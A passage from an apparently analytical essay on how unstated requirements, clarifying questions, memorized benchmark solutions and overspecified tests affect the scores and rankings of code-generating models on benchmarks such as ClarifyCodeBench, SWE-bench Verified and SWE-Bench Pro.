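Liang and colleagues compared rules and examples more cleanly. For each of their twenty pairs of rules, they kept the description and three example inputs fixed and changed only the expected outputs. For "Remove duplicates from a list", the input [3, 1, 3, 2] came with the output [3, 1, 2] in one prompt and [1, 2, 3] in the other. They graded the programs on new inputs. In a separate condition, they stated the rule in words. They used six sets of inputs per pair of rules, for a total of 120 cases, and ran each case three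 times.

Given only the description, all five models usually followed the more common rule, which Liang and colleagues label A, such as keeping the order of first occurrence. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which they followed the less common rule, B, under each condition. The last column shows the percentage of cases in which the model followed A when the examples showed A and B when they showed B.

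| Model | B, description only | B, from examples | B, stated in words | Followed both sets of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 10.0 | 21.1 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5.8 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.8 | 32.5 | 88.6 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 25.0 | 66.9 | 100.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 | 65.8 |

The two largest models never failed when the prompt stated the rule in words, but they missed the less usual rule about three times in ten when the prompt gave only examples. Lack of programming skill therefore can't explain the gap for these models. Lack of skill explains part of it for the two oldest models, which often failed even when the prompt stated the rule.

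The failures were concentrated in particular rules. Qwen3.8 followed both sets of examples every time for nine of the twenty pairs, and never did so for three others. Nandan and Kumar's digit-counting problem fits this pattern, with 25 successes for one reading and none for the other. Liang and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, so these models might do better in normal use.

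Examples can affect the code a model writes. In tests by Liang and colleagues, Qwen3.8 scored 70.9% on MBPP+ with no examples, 79.5% with examples showing correct outputs, and 47.4% with examples showing incorrect ones. The model evidently followed the incorrect examples in many cases where it would otherwise have followed the description.

Choosing examples that are good at catching bugs doesn't seem to help much either, since an example can expose a wrong program without making the right rule obvious. In another experiment, one set of three tests caught 30.3 percentage points more faulty programs than another, but using it in the prompt changed the models' scores by only -0.6 to +1.1 points.

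The table suggests that newer and larger models follow examples better, but the models also differ in training. In contrast, *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of conflicts between prompts and what models learned in training, found that models tended to rely more on their trained knowledge when they were larger and when the task was easier. Models may therefore keep some defaults that conflict with the prompt, even as they get better at programming.

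A model can also fail to follow new information without falling back on an old habit. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven older models descriptions of 270 recent changes to Python libraries. Without the full documentation, the generated code used the updated function in 74.64% of cases on average. Among the failures to use it, only 16.4% involved the old version of the function, while 42.1% left the required function out, so a grader who blamed every failure on habit would be wrong about most of them.

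### Larger projects

The same difficulty appears in whole software projects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork. Given only the incomplete initial request, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%. Given the complete requirements, they passed 75% and 71%. Missing information again explains most of the failures, but the models still failed an average of 27% of the tasks with complete requirements.

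Li and colleagues also let nine models question a simulated client, then tested the models' understanding of the requirements separately from their code. For 6.1% to 7.8% of the 512 requirements, depending on the model, the model answered correctly but wrote faulty code. The models also gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. These figures don't show whether the faulty code followed a default or contained a bug.

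Developers often write lasting instructions for coding agents in a project file such as AGENTS.md. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 such instructions against code that agents had contributed to real projects. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but the median was 100%, because agents followed many instructions every time and others almost never. Only 71.3% of the automatic checks in a manually reviewed sample tested the instruction correctly. The study also can't show what the agents would have done without the file, so some of the instructions with perfect compliance may only describe what agents do by default.

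None of these studies tests a current frontier model on the same unspecified detail in three forms: a bare example, an example with the detail named, and a rule with a clear scope. Repeating the digit-counting problem in all three forms with Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5 would take little effort and would show whether the 0 out of 25 result came from the model's age or the lack of an explanation.

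## How can a lucky default raise a score?

Tests check what a program does, so a program based on a correct guess scores the same as one based on the user's answer. Suppose each task in a benchmark has one unspecified requirement, and a simulated user will answer questions about it. Model A never asks, but its default matches what the user wants on 80% of the tasks, and it makes no coding mistakes. Model B always asks, but implements the answer correctly only 80% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 80%.

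This tie depends on the benchmark's targets. If A always follows convention, its match rate is the share of tasks with a conventional target.

| Tasks with a conventional target | Pass@1 of model A | Pass@1 of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 0% | 0% | 80% |

A benchmark author can therefore change which model ranks first by choosing more or fewer unusual targets. For a user who wants the contest version of the running example, model A always fails and model B succeeds four times out of five.

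Most benchmarks don't provide anyone the model can ask about a missing requirement. If it asks anyway, the grader marks the question as a failure, so guessing earns a higher score on average even if the guess is right only one time in ten.

The same problem arises when tasks have several open points. If a model settles each point correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes a task with *k* points with probability *p*ᵏ. For *p* = 0.8, that is 64% with two points and about 51% with three. For a model that asks about some points and guesses the rest,

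$$p = a\,r + (1-a)\,m$$

where *a* is the share of points it asks about, *r* is its success rate after an answer, and *m* is its match rate on the others. A model that never asks and has *m* = 0.8 gets *p* = 0.8. So does one that always asks and has *r* = 0.8, and so does one that asks half the time with *r* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.7. The pass rate alone can't distinguish these three models, however many open points the tasks have.

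Independence between points is a strong assumption. Suppose 80% of the tasks have conventional targets on every point and the other 20% have them on none. Model A then passes 80% of the tasks however many points each has, while Model B's pass rate falls with every extra answer it must implement. In this case, Model A scores higher even though it never asks.

### ClarifyCodeBench

To see how much a model relies on guessing, an evaluator has to record the questions the model asks as well as its test results. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *ClarifyCodeBench* with 419 tasks from LiveCodeBench. Two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each task and wrote a key question and its answer for each deletion. They removed one detail from 199 tasks, two from 169 and three from 51, for a total of 690 (1.65 per task).

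Fang and colleagues give "Output the square of A + B" as an example of an ambiguous requirement. It could mean (A + B)² or A² + B, so for A = 2 and B = 3 the answer is either 25 or 7. They sort the missing details into ten types.

| Type | Example of a key question |
|---|---|
| Terminology | What do the symbols in the grid stand for? |
| Behaviour | Should the operation change the original object or return a new one? |
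| Edge cases | What should the program return if no solution exists? |
| Indices and ranges | Do positions count from 0 or from 1? |
| Ordering and atomicity | Do updates happen one by one or all at once? |
| Output format | Does each answer go on its own line? |
| Comparison rules | Which item wins a tie? |
| Units | Is the result in seconds or minutes? |
| Collection semantics | What makes an element active? |
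| Numerical precision | How many decimal places should the output have? |

Terminology and output format are the most common types. In the running example, the missing value would count as an edge case and the tie-break as a comparison rule.

At each turn, the model must either ask one question or return its final program. GPT-4o checks three times whether the question matches one of the task's key questions, and the majority result is used. If the question matches, the model receives the recorded answer. Otherwise, it receives a standard reply that there is no ambiguity on that point. This continues for up to six rounds, and the hidden tests then grade the program. GPT-4o's decisions agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of questions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

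The main measure of the questions is the Turn-discounted Key Question Rate (TKQR), which rewards a model for asking key questions early. Let *n* be the number of questions the model asks and *K* the number of key questions for the task. Let *h*ᵢ be 1 if question *i* matches a key question that the model hasn't asked before, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

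Suppose a model in the running example asks about the missing value, the maximum length of the list, and ties, in that order. Its first and third questions match, so the numerator is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The denominator is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and TKQR is 0.92. If the model asks only about the missing value and then writes its program, both sums equal 1, so it gets a perfect TKQR even though it guessed the tie-break. TKQR is therefore a better measure of how well a model uses its questions than of how many gaps it closes. A second measure, Optimal Round Adherence, depends only on whether the number of rounds is close to the ideal.

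The next table shows the results without extended reasoning, except for GPT-5, which Fang and colleagues ran only with extended reasoning. The last column is the first pass rate divided by the second.

| Model | Questions per task | TKQR | Pass@1, details missing | Pass@1, full requirement | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7% | 47.5% | 58% |
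| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1% | 52.5% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2% | 35.0% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1% | 50.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8% | 43.8% | 68% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 asked more than five times as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their pass rates differ by less than one point, and both kept about 78% of the score they get with full requirements. Pass@1 therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3.2 usually asks a question while Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually doesn't.

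Claude must have settled most of the missing details without help. It asked only 0.29 questions per task, so even if every question had matched a missing detail, it could have covered at most 18% of the 1.65 details missing per task. DeepSeek also had to guess on most of the tasks with one missing detail, because it asked the key question on only 30% of them, so it only partly fits model B.

The 78% figures are less exact than they look, because the two pass rates probably come from different tasks. No number of passes out of 419 rounds to 50.0%, but all the full-requirement scores fit a set of 80 tasks. *CONTRA*, a follow-up paper by Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), mentions 80 fully specified tasks that come with the benchmark. With 80 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of more than five percentage points.

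Some programs fail because they break a rule that the requirement still states, rather than because they guess wrong. In one task, the requirement describes a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0. After the students deleted a later sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card, a model wrote a program that starts with an empty stack and crashes, even though the opening sentence about the 100 cards still ruled that out. In another task, the students removed an example from a request for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The model's program turned ABC into ABCCBA, although ABCBA is shorter and the request still included the word "shortest".

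### Which gaps models ask about

The five models that ran without extended reasoning rarely asked about comparison rules, which include ties. The best rate of asking the key question was 12.5% in those cases and 16.7% for collection semantics, but three models reached 66.7% on units and 100% on numerical precision. These percentages look like one in eight, one in six and two in three, so some types may have very few cases, and the exact ranking isn't reliable.

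Still, the low rate for comparison rules makes sense, because a model that takes the first candidate by default is unlikely to ask about ties. If the benchmark's target also takes the first, the model gets full credit even though it may not have detected the ambiguity.

Passing a task with several gaps depends even more on defaults. When two details were missing, the most successful model asked both key questions on only 8% of tasks. When three were missing, almost no model asked all three. Nearly every pass on a three-gap task must therefore include at least one detail the model guessed, remembered or worked out from the remaining text. Newer models also miss most key questions when prompted directly, according to the CONTRA paper.

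### An earlier attempt with HumanEval

Wu and Fard (2024) had already tried to measure models' questions as well as their code in *HumanEvalComm*. One software engineer rewrote the 164 HumanEval descriptions by hand to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, and another reviewed the changes. Some versions combine two defects, for a total of 762 problems. The prompt lets the model being tested write code or ask questions. The communication rate is the share of first responses that contain no code. GPT-3.5 judges whether the questions are good and answers them, and the model being tested then writes its program.

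These are the results for the incomplete versions, which omit part of the description and often its examples.

| Model | Communication rate | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 1.3% | 76.8% | 47.0% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 7.7% | 29.9% | 15.2% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 31.7% | 65.6% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 48.7% | 71.8% | 45.1% |

CodeQwen almost never asked clarifying questions and DeepSeek Coder asked them about half the time, yet their pass rates were nearly equal. Wu and Fard wanted their edits to the task descriptions to make correct code impossible without a question, but some of the missing details are easy to guess. The original task 42 asks for a list "with elements incremented by 1". The incomplete version stops after "incremented" and has no examples, but the function is called `incr_list` and most programmers would add 1, so a model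 can pass by following convention.

However, this experiment can't show how much of CodeQwen's score came from guessing. GPT-3.5, which answered the models' questions, saw the original description and sometimes revealed the missing detail even when a model's response contained no question. In a manual check, this happened in 40.7% of such responses for CodeQwen and 38.0% for DeepSeek Coder, but only 0.9% for ChatGPT. Wu and Fard acknowledge that these leaks may have inflated the pass rates.

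In a separate test of ChatGPT, Wu and Fard removed a random block containing half the words of each description. ChatGPT asked questions in only 5.5% of its responses, and its programs passed 41.1% of the individual tests, compared with 66.5% for the full descriptions. With 90% of the words removed, it asked questions in 54.1% of its responses and its programs passed 44.8% of the tests. These figures aren't comparable with pass@1, which requires a program to pass every test, but they show that a model can pass many tests with half the description missing while rarely asking questions.

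Wu and Fard also show that ordinary grading can lower the score of a model that responds with clarifying questions. Their agent Okanagan, which adds a separate step for such questions to ChatGPT, scored 39.6% on the modified problems, compared with 31.3% for ChatGPT alone, but 27.5% on the original HumanEval, compared with 65.6% for ChatGPT. The original problems need no clarification, and the grading required code in the first response, so every needless question counted as a failed program.

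### Repositories and longer tasks

A coding agent working in a large project can often find a missing detail by reading files or running code. If it writes a correct program without asking any questions, it may therefore have found the detail instead of guessing it.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, studied such agents with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. Each report comes with tests for the developers' fix. GPT-4o shortened the reports so that they left out important details. Agents then worked in one of three settings:

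- **Full:** the agent gets the complete report.
- **Hidden:** the agent gets the short report and has no one to ask.
- **Interaction:** the agent gets the short report and can question a simulated user who has the complete one.

When the prompt required agents to ask questions in the Interaction setting, every model solved significantly more problems than in the Hidden setting, with improvements of up to 74%. Defaults and exploration therefore didn't make up for all the missing information. But agents almost never asked unless the prompt told them to. Even when a prompt stressed that success depended on asking, Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions about any of the shortened reports, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 18% of them.

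Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 Coder's correct assumptions may have inflated its Hidden score. In one task, a program had to interpret two-digit years in web dates. The agent recalled internet standards and a C-language convention, assumed that the existing cutoff year was wrong, and wrote a correct solution. It could have used general knowledge of dates or remembered this particular fix.

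In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a comparison close to the one between models A and B. They removed details from tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a similar benchmark, and ran agents with and without a simulated user. The scores are pass@3, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Trials with a question | Original task | Details missing, no user | Details missing, with user |
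|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 88% | 69% | 91% |

Claude leads by ten points when the test has no user, but GPT-5.2 leads by twelve when it includes one. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests would pick a different model depending on which one it was.

Claude already led by eight points on the original tasks, so better guesses don't explain its lead in the first test. Without a user to ask, the two models kept similar shares of their original scores, 82% and 78%. The bigger difference is that GPT-5.2 recovered the lost information by asking and Claude didn't.

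Pass@3 can also make guessing look more reliable than it is. A model that chooses between two readings at random has a 50% chance of being right on any one attempt, but an 87.5% chance of being right at least once in three. A model that makes the same choice every time doesn't benefit from the extra attempts in this way.

A model's tendency to ask isn't fixed either. Pu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of trials on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 23% for the same model on underspecified tasks from the same benchmark. The figures are 87% and 52% for GPT-5.2, and 32% and 0% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate evidently depends a lot on the set-up, so the same model could look like A in one evaluation and more like B in another.

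*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks with missing details that agents would be very unlikely to guess, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick" in a racing database. It includes only tasks that the reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% with full information and GPT-5.4 solved 86.0%. When the agents had to ask for the missing details, the scores fell to 39.3% and 17.3%, and the gap between them grew from about five points to 22.

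These scores are low partly because a typical task has three to five gaps and the agent must resolve all of them. But they show that two models with similar scores on complete requirements can differ widely when they can't rely on defaults.

A wrong default can also go unpenalized because the score doesn't check it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four agent programs on 48 tasks. When restrictions were left unclear or unstated, such as which files an agent may read, the share of completed tasks fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share of runs that respected the intended restrictions fell by 73. A completion score would therefore give agents credit for finished tasks even when they guessed the restrictions wrong.

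### Memorized details

A model can also fill a gap from memory if it has seen the original problem. Suppose it remembers a share *ρ* of the missing details and uses its defaults for the rest, which match the original at rate *m*. Its apparent match rate is then *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*m*. If *m* is 0.7 and *ρ* is 0.2, the apparent rate is 76%, although the model would match only 70% of the missing details on new tasks.

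A model can get lucky in this way even when the target is unconventional. Nobody would guess the contest's -(len(x) + 1), but a model trained on the contest's solutions might reproduce it. Unusual targets can therefore detect reliance on convention but not memorized answers.

ClarifyCodeBench takes its tasks from public contests. Fang and colleagues favoured recent problems, but they warn that some models may have seen the problems before and know what they mean, so the results may overestimate how well those models handle ambiguity. They didn't measure the size of the effect.

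The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` in the web framework Django. The problem report doesn't explicitly ask for it, and no common convention would lead a programmer to that name. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1.

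OpenAI then had GPT-5 try to extract details of the benchmark from three other models over up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced part of a task description and its fix, including the exact pattern for valid usernames, after a prompt that identified the task only by its number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint.

These are selected examples, and OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the models have memorized. Producing a fix on request doesn't prove that a model uses the memorized fix when it solves the task normally, although the `edit_only` case suggests that it can. Even a few such cases could matter, because the 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark and the best published score had risen by only 6.0 percentage points in the preceding six months. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended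 SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorization.

### When a correct guess deserves credit

Calling a correct guess "lucky" can seem unfair, because the guess spares the user a question. Pu and colleagues write that asking interrupts the user, delays the work and can reduce the user's trust.

In one experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a prompt that described the user as a busy executive led the model to ask 124 questions and raised the average progress score by 16.7 points. When the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, so on average each added less than half as much as one of the first 124.

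Whether a question is worth asking depends on the costs. Let a correct program be worth 1, let a wrong one cost *w*, and let a question cost *c*. Asking is better than guessing when

$$(r-m)(1+w) > c$$

For models A and B, *r* and *m* are both 0.8, so the left side is zero and guessing is better if asking a question has any downside. If asking raises the success rate from 0.8 to 0.95 and a wrong program does no harm, asking is worthwhile as long as its downside is less than 0.15 times the value of a correct program. If a wrong program does harm equal to three times the value of a correct one, that limit rises to 0.6. An assistant that suggests a few lines for a programmer to check should therefore ask fewer questions than an agent that changes a payment system.

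Trinh and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds without asking was lucky and that its success is "fragile and unreproducible". The success is fragile, because the next user may want something else. But it is often reproducible, since models frequently make the same choice in every sample, so someone who always wants the conventional version can rely on it.

A correct default should count toward a benchmark score if the score is meant to predict how often a tool will satisfy people who write short requests and don't want to answer questions. The prediction works only if the benchmark's targets resemble what those people want. If the score is meant to compare programming skill, or to help choose an agent for a company with unusual rules, credit for correct guesses can put the wrong model first.

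## How can an unlucky default lower a score?

A benchmark can also fail a program that most programmers would accept. This happens when the requirement leaves a point open, the model's default differs from the choice in the reference solution, and the hidden tests include an input for which the two choices give different results. Such a test is overspecified because it checks for a detail the requirement never states.

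MBPP task 294, the maximum of a list that mixes numbers and strings, is a simple case. Richter and Papadakis mention three possible readings: the largest number, the largest integer, and the string that comes last in alphabetical order. Here is what each gives for two small lists:

| Input | Largest number | Largest integer | Last string |
|---|---|---|---|
| ['fig', 3, 5, 'pear'] | 5 | 5 | 'pear' |
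| ['fig', 3, 4.5, 'pear'] | 4.5 | 3 | 'pear' |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 interpreted the task as finding the largest number, but the tests require the largest integer. Both interpretations give the same answer for the first list, but they give different answers for any list whose largest number is a decimal. The model's interpretation is arguably better, since few people would call 3 the maximum of a list that contains 4.5.

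Richter and Papadakis list twelve defective MBPP tasks, of which four are ambiguous (including task 294), five are incomplete and three are contradictory. They identified these by hand and don't describe a systematic search, so there may be others.

### Tasks that every model fails

In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues looked for tasks that every model fails. They had each of six models write one program per task for 865 tasks from four benchmarks, including BigCodeBench-Hard, the most difficult part of BigCodeBench. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Coder, GPT-4o, Mistral 3.2 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. On 114 tasks, all six models failed, and the researchers compared the programs for those tasks with the tests they had failed. The next table shows the number of failures for two of the models and for all six together.

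| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | All six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 2 | 32 | 1 |
| MBPP | 378 | 11 | 32 | 2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 54 | 100 | 35 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 109 | 101 | 76 |

Sharifloo and colleagues write that many failures on BigCodeBench-Hard come from vague prompts combined with overspecified tests, but they don't give a percentage. It can't be worked out from their counts either, because they sort the failures into four kinds of model mistake, none of which is ambiguity. For example, one task is to convert the files in a folder to CSV, and all six models ignored files in subfolders. The researchers call this a mishandled edge case, but their summary of the task doesn't mention subfolders, so the task could equally have left open whether to include them.

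Some indirect evidence suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain why models fail. On LiveCodeBench, models failed more often when the reference solution was longer and more complex, but on BigCodeBench-Hard this relationship was weak and not statistically significant. A weak relationship would be expected if many BigCodeBench-Hard failures depended on unstated details, though other causes could also produce it.

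Llama had the fewest failures on BigCodeBench-Hard, although it was much weaker than Claude on the other three benchmarks. To find out why, Sharifloo and colleagues read the tasks that only Llama had solved. In task 147, a program has to go through a range of internet addresses. The first address normally identifies the network and the last is for broadcasting to every device, so Python's standard method for listing the devices on a network leaves both out. Claude followed this convention and failed, while Llama passed by going through every address, as the prompt literally asked.

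Claude may not have been merely unlucky here. If a prompt asks for all the addresses in a range, the plain meaning includes the first and the last, but Claude left them out, as a network engineer would usually want. Llama's overall lead over Claude is also only eight tasks out of 148, with one program per task, so chance may account for part of it.

### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

The best evidence on overspecified tests comes from tasks in real software projects. In SWE-bench, the larger collection from which OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified, each task's tests come from the pull request that resolved the reported problem, or issue. The agent never sees this pull request, which contains the proposed code change and the developers' discussion of it.

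One issue reports that a function in the scikit-learn library ignores its `copy` argument. An agent could reasonably respond by making the argument work. The test instead requires a deprecation warning for the argument, with exact wording that mentions versions 0.22 and 0.24. The developers arrived at this wording while discussing the pull request.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task. At least one reviewer found the issue seriously underspecified in 38.3% of tasks, and at least one thought the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other defects, so at least 31% were flagged for both problems. These numbers are probably too high, because a single reviewer's objection was enough and OpenAI itself thought the filter was likely overzealous.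 *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, which found that only 10.0% of the issues lacked necessary information, such as a required name or an exact string.

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified all passed OpenAI's review. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of them still contain errors. In February 2026, OpenAI published a less favourable audit. It covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious defects in 59.4%:

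- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforce a particular implementation. In a task for the code checker pylint, they import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. A program without a function of that name fails before the tests can check what it does.
- In 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent receives only one of them.
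- The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

These percentages correspond to 49, 26 and 7 tasks, or 82 in total. They don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed. But even if the 362 unaudited tasks have no flaws, the 82 flawed ones make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is well above Epoch AI's estimate.

### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro adds human-written requirements meant to fill gaps in the original issues. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark after an audit of its 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers, five per task, counted 249 (34.1%).

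Not all of these defects involve unstated details. Some tests are too weak and accept incomplete fixes, which raises scores. The agents named this as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. That leaves about 23% (agents) and 25% (engineers) with overly strict tests, incomplete prompts, or misleading prompts. In one misleading prompt, the examples show a line that begins with one space, but the tests require two, so a model that follows the prompt fails whatever its defaults are.

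In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) separated the defects more fully. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and classified each of those 480 by its main defect.

| Main defect | Tasks | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 141 | 19.3% |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | 2.1% |
| Tests are insufficient | 34 | 4.7% |
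| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 22 | 3.0% |
| Grading program or environment is faulty | 247 | 33.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 21 | 2.9% |

Faulty grading was therefore a more common defect than unstated requirements. Not all of the 141 tasks in the first row lowered models' scores. Dan and colleagues added most of the missing details in a final review of the whole benchmark, and models may have guessed many of them correctly before they were added.

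One of these tasks clearly lowered scores. It asks for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. If the program can't read an application's name, it has to use the name of the application's folder. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`, and the instructions didn't say to remove the `.app` ending. None of the agents that Dan and colleagues had run on the original version passed. After they added the missing detail, all five systems they tested passed.

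Newer benchmarks can also have underspecified prompts. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *TestJack* (2026) finds underspecified prompts in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%). Such a gap doesn't always lower the score. In one task, the prompt doesn't specify how a log window starts when automatic scrolling is off, but the official tests check the starting state only with scrolling on, where both readings give the same result.

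### Would the failed programs have passed?

A program that fails an overspecified test may also contain bugs. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for overspecified tests in SWE-bench Verified. They gave two models each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable fix would fail. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%), and 258 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

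One flagged task concerns a date selector in the web framework Django that crashes when someone submits a very large year. The task is to stop the crash, but the issue doesn't specify what the selector should return. The tests pass only if it returns the string "0-0-0", a sentinel value that, like the contest's -(len(x) + 1), hardly anyone would guess.

The 30 best submissions to the benchmark's leaderboard, each combining a model with an agent program, solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the difference in solve rates was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

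Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged requirements and reran 2,186 patches (code changes) that had failed, of which 61% passed. Because weaker tests will pass more patches, they also forced the model to loosen tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches in those tasks passed. The difference suggests that many of the rejected patches were sound, but some of the 61% are probably wrong. For example, one loosened pylint test would accept `/tmp/pylint` as the place to store data, which the issue doesn't support.

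Another approach is to keep the tests unchanged and state the missing detail in the task. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, did this for part of SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training models. A small Qwen model had tried each task eight times before the repairs. Afterwards, it passed each repaired task an average of 2.1 more times, while its passes on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its passes from zero to seven. These gains can't come from weaker tests, but an added requirement may also hint at the solution. Zhang and colleagues had two models check for such hints.

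They also found that when a model repeatedly fails a task, the test is often bad. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of the tasks the model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

### Rankings and ceilings

Overspecified tests can rank one model above another that programs equally well. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 80 of them complete and 20 with one open point each. Models C and D both solve 72 of the complete tasks, and both write defensible, bug-free programs for the other 20. C always settles the open point by convention, while D always takes the words literally. The hidden tests for each of these 20 tasks accept only one of the two readings.

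| Tests that want the conventional reading | Tests that want the literal reading | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | 86 | 78 |
| 10 | 10 | 82 | 82 |
| 6 | 14 | 78 | 86 |

An eight-point lead can therefore come entirely from the habits of whoever wrote the reference solutions. If the tests accepted both readings, each model would score 92.

The tests also cap the score. In the first row, C could solve all 80 complete tasks and still get only 94. In general, if a share *f* of the tasks have overspecified tests and the model's default matches the required detail on a share *m* of those, the highest score it can reach is

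$$1 - f(1-m)$$

For C in the first row, *f* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.7, which gives 0.94. If no model could match the unstated details in the 82 defective tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, the limit would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the room for improvement may have been closer to three points than the apparent 19. A model can exceed the limit if it guesses a detail or has memorized it, as GPT-5.2 had with `edit_only`.

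Aggarwal and Hu found that if every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as correct, each of the 30 leaderboard submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 would change rank. The agent JoyCode originally solved 373 tasks, and GPT-5.2, in a simple agent program, solved 359. With the extra credit, GPT-5.2 would lead by 419 to 406. The new scores are upper limits because some of the patches are wrong.

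The results on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro also suggest a ceiling. The best system solved 638 of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%), and each task was solved by at least one system. The best pass rate OpenAI reported in July on the original version was 80.3%. Newer models, the removal of 89 tasks and better grading programs contributed to the increase, so stating the missing requirements explains only part of it.

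Correcting only the tests that are too strict would make models look better than they are, because many tests are too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

### Conventions a programmer could find

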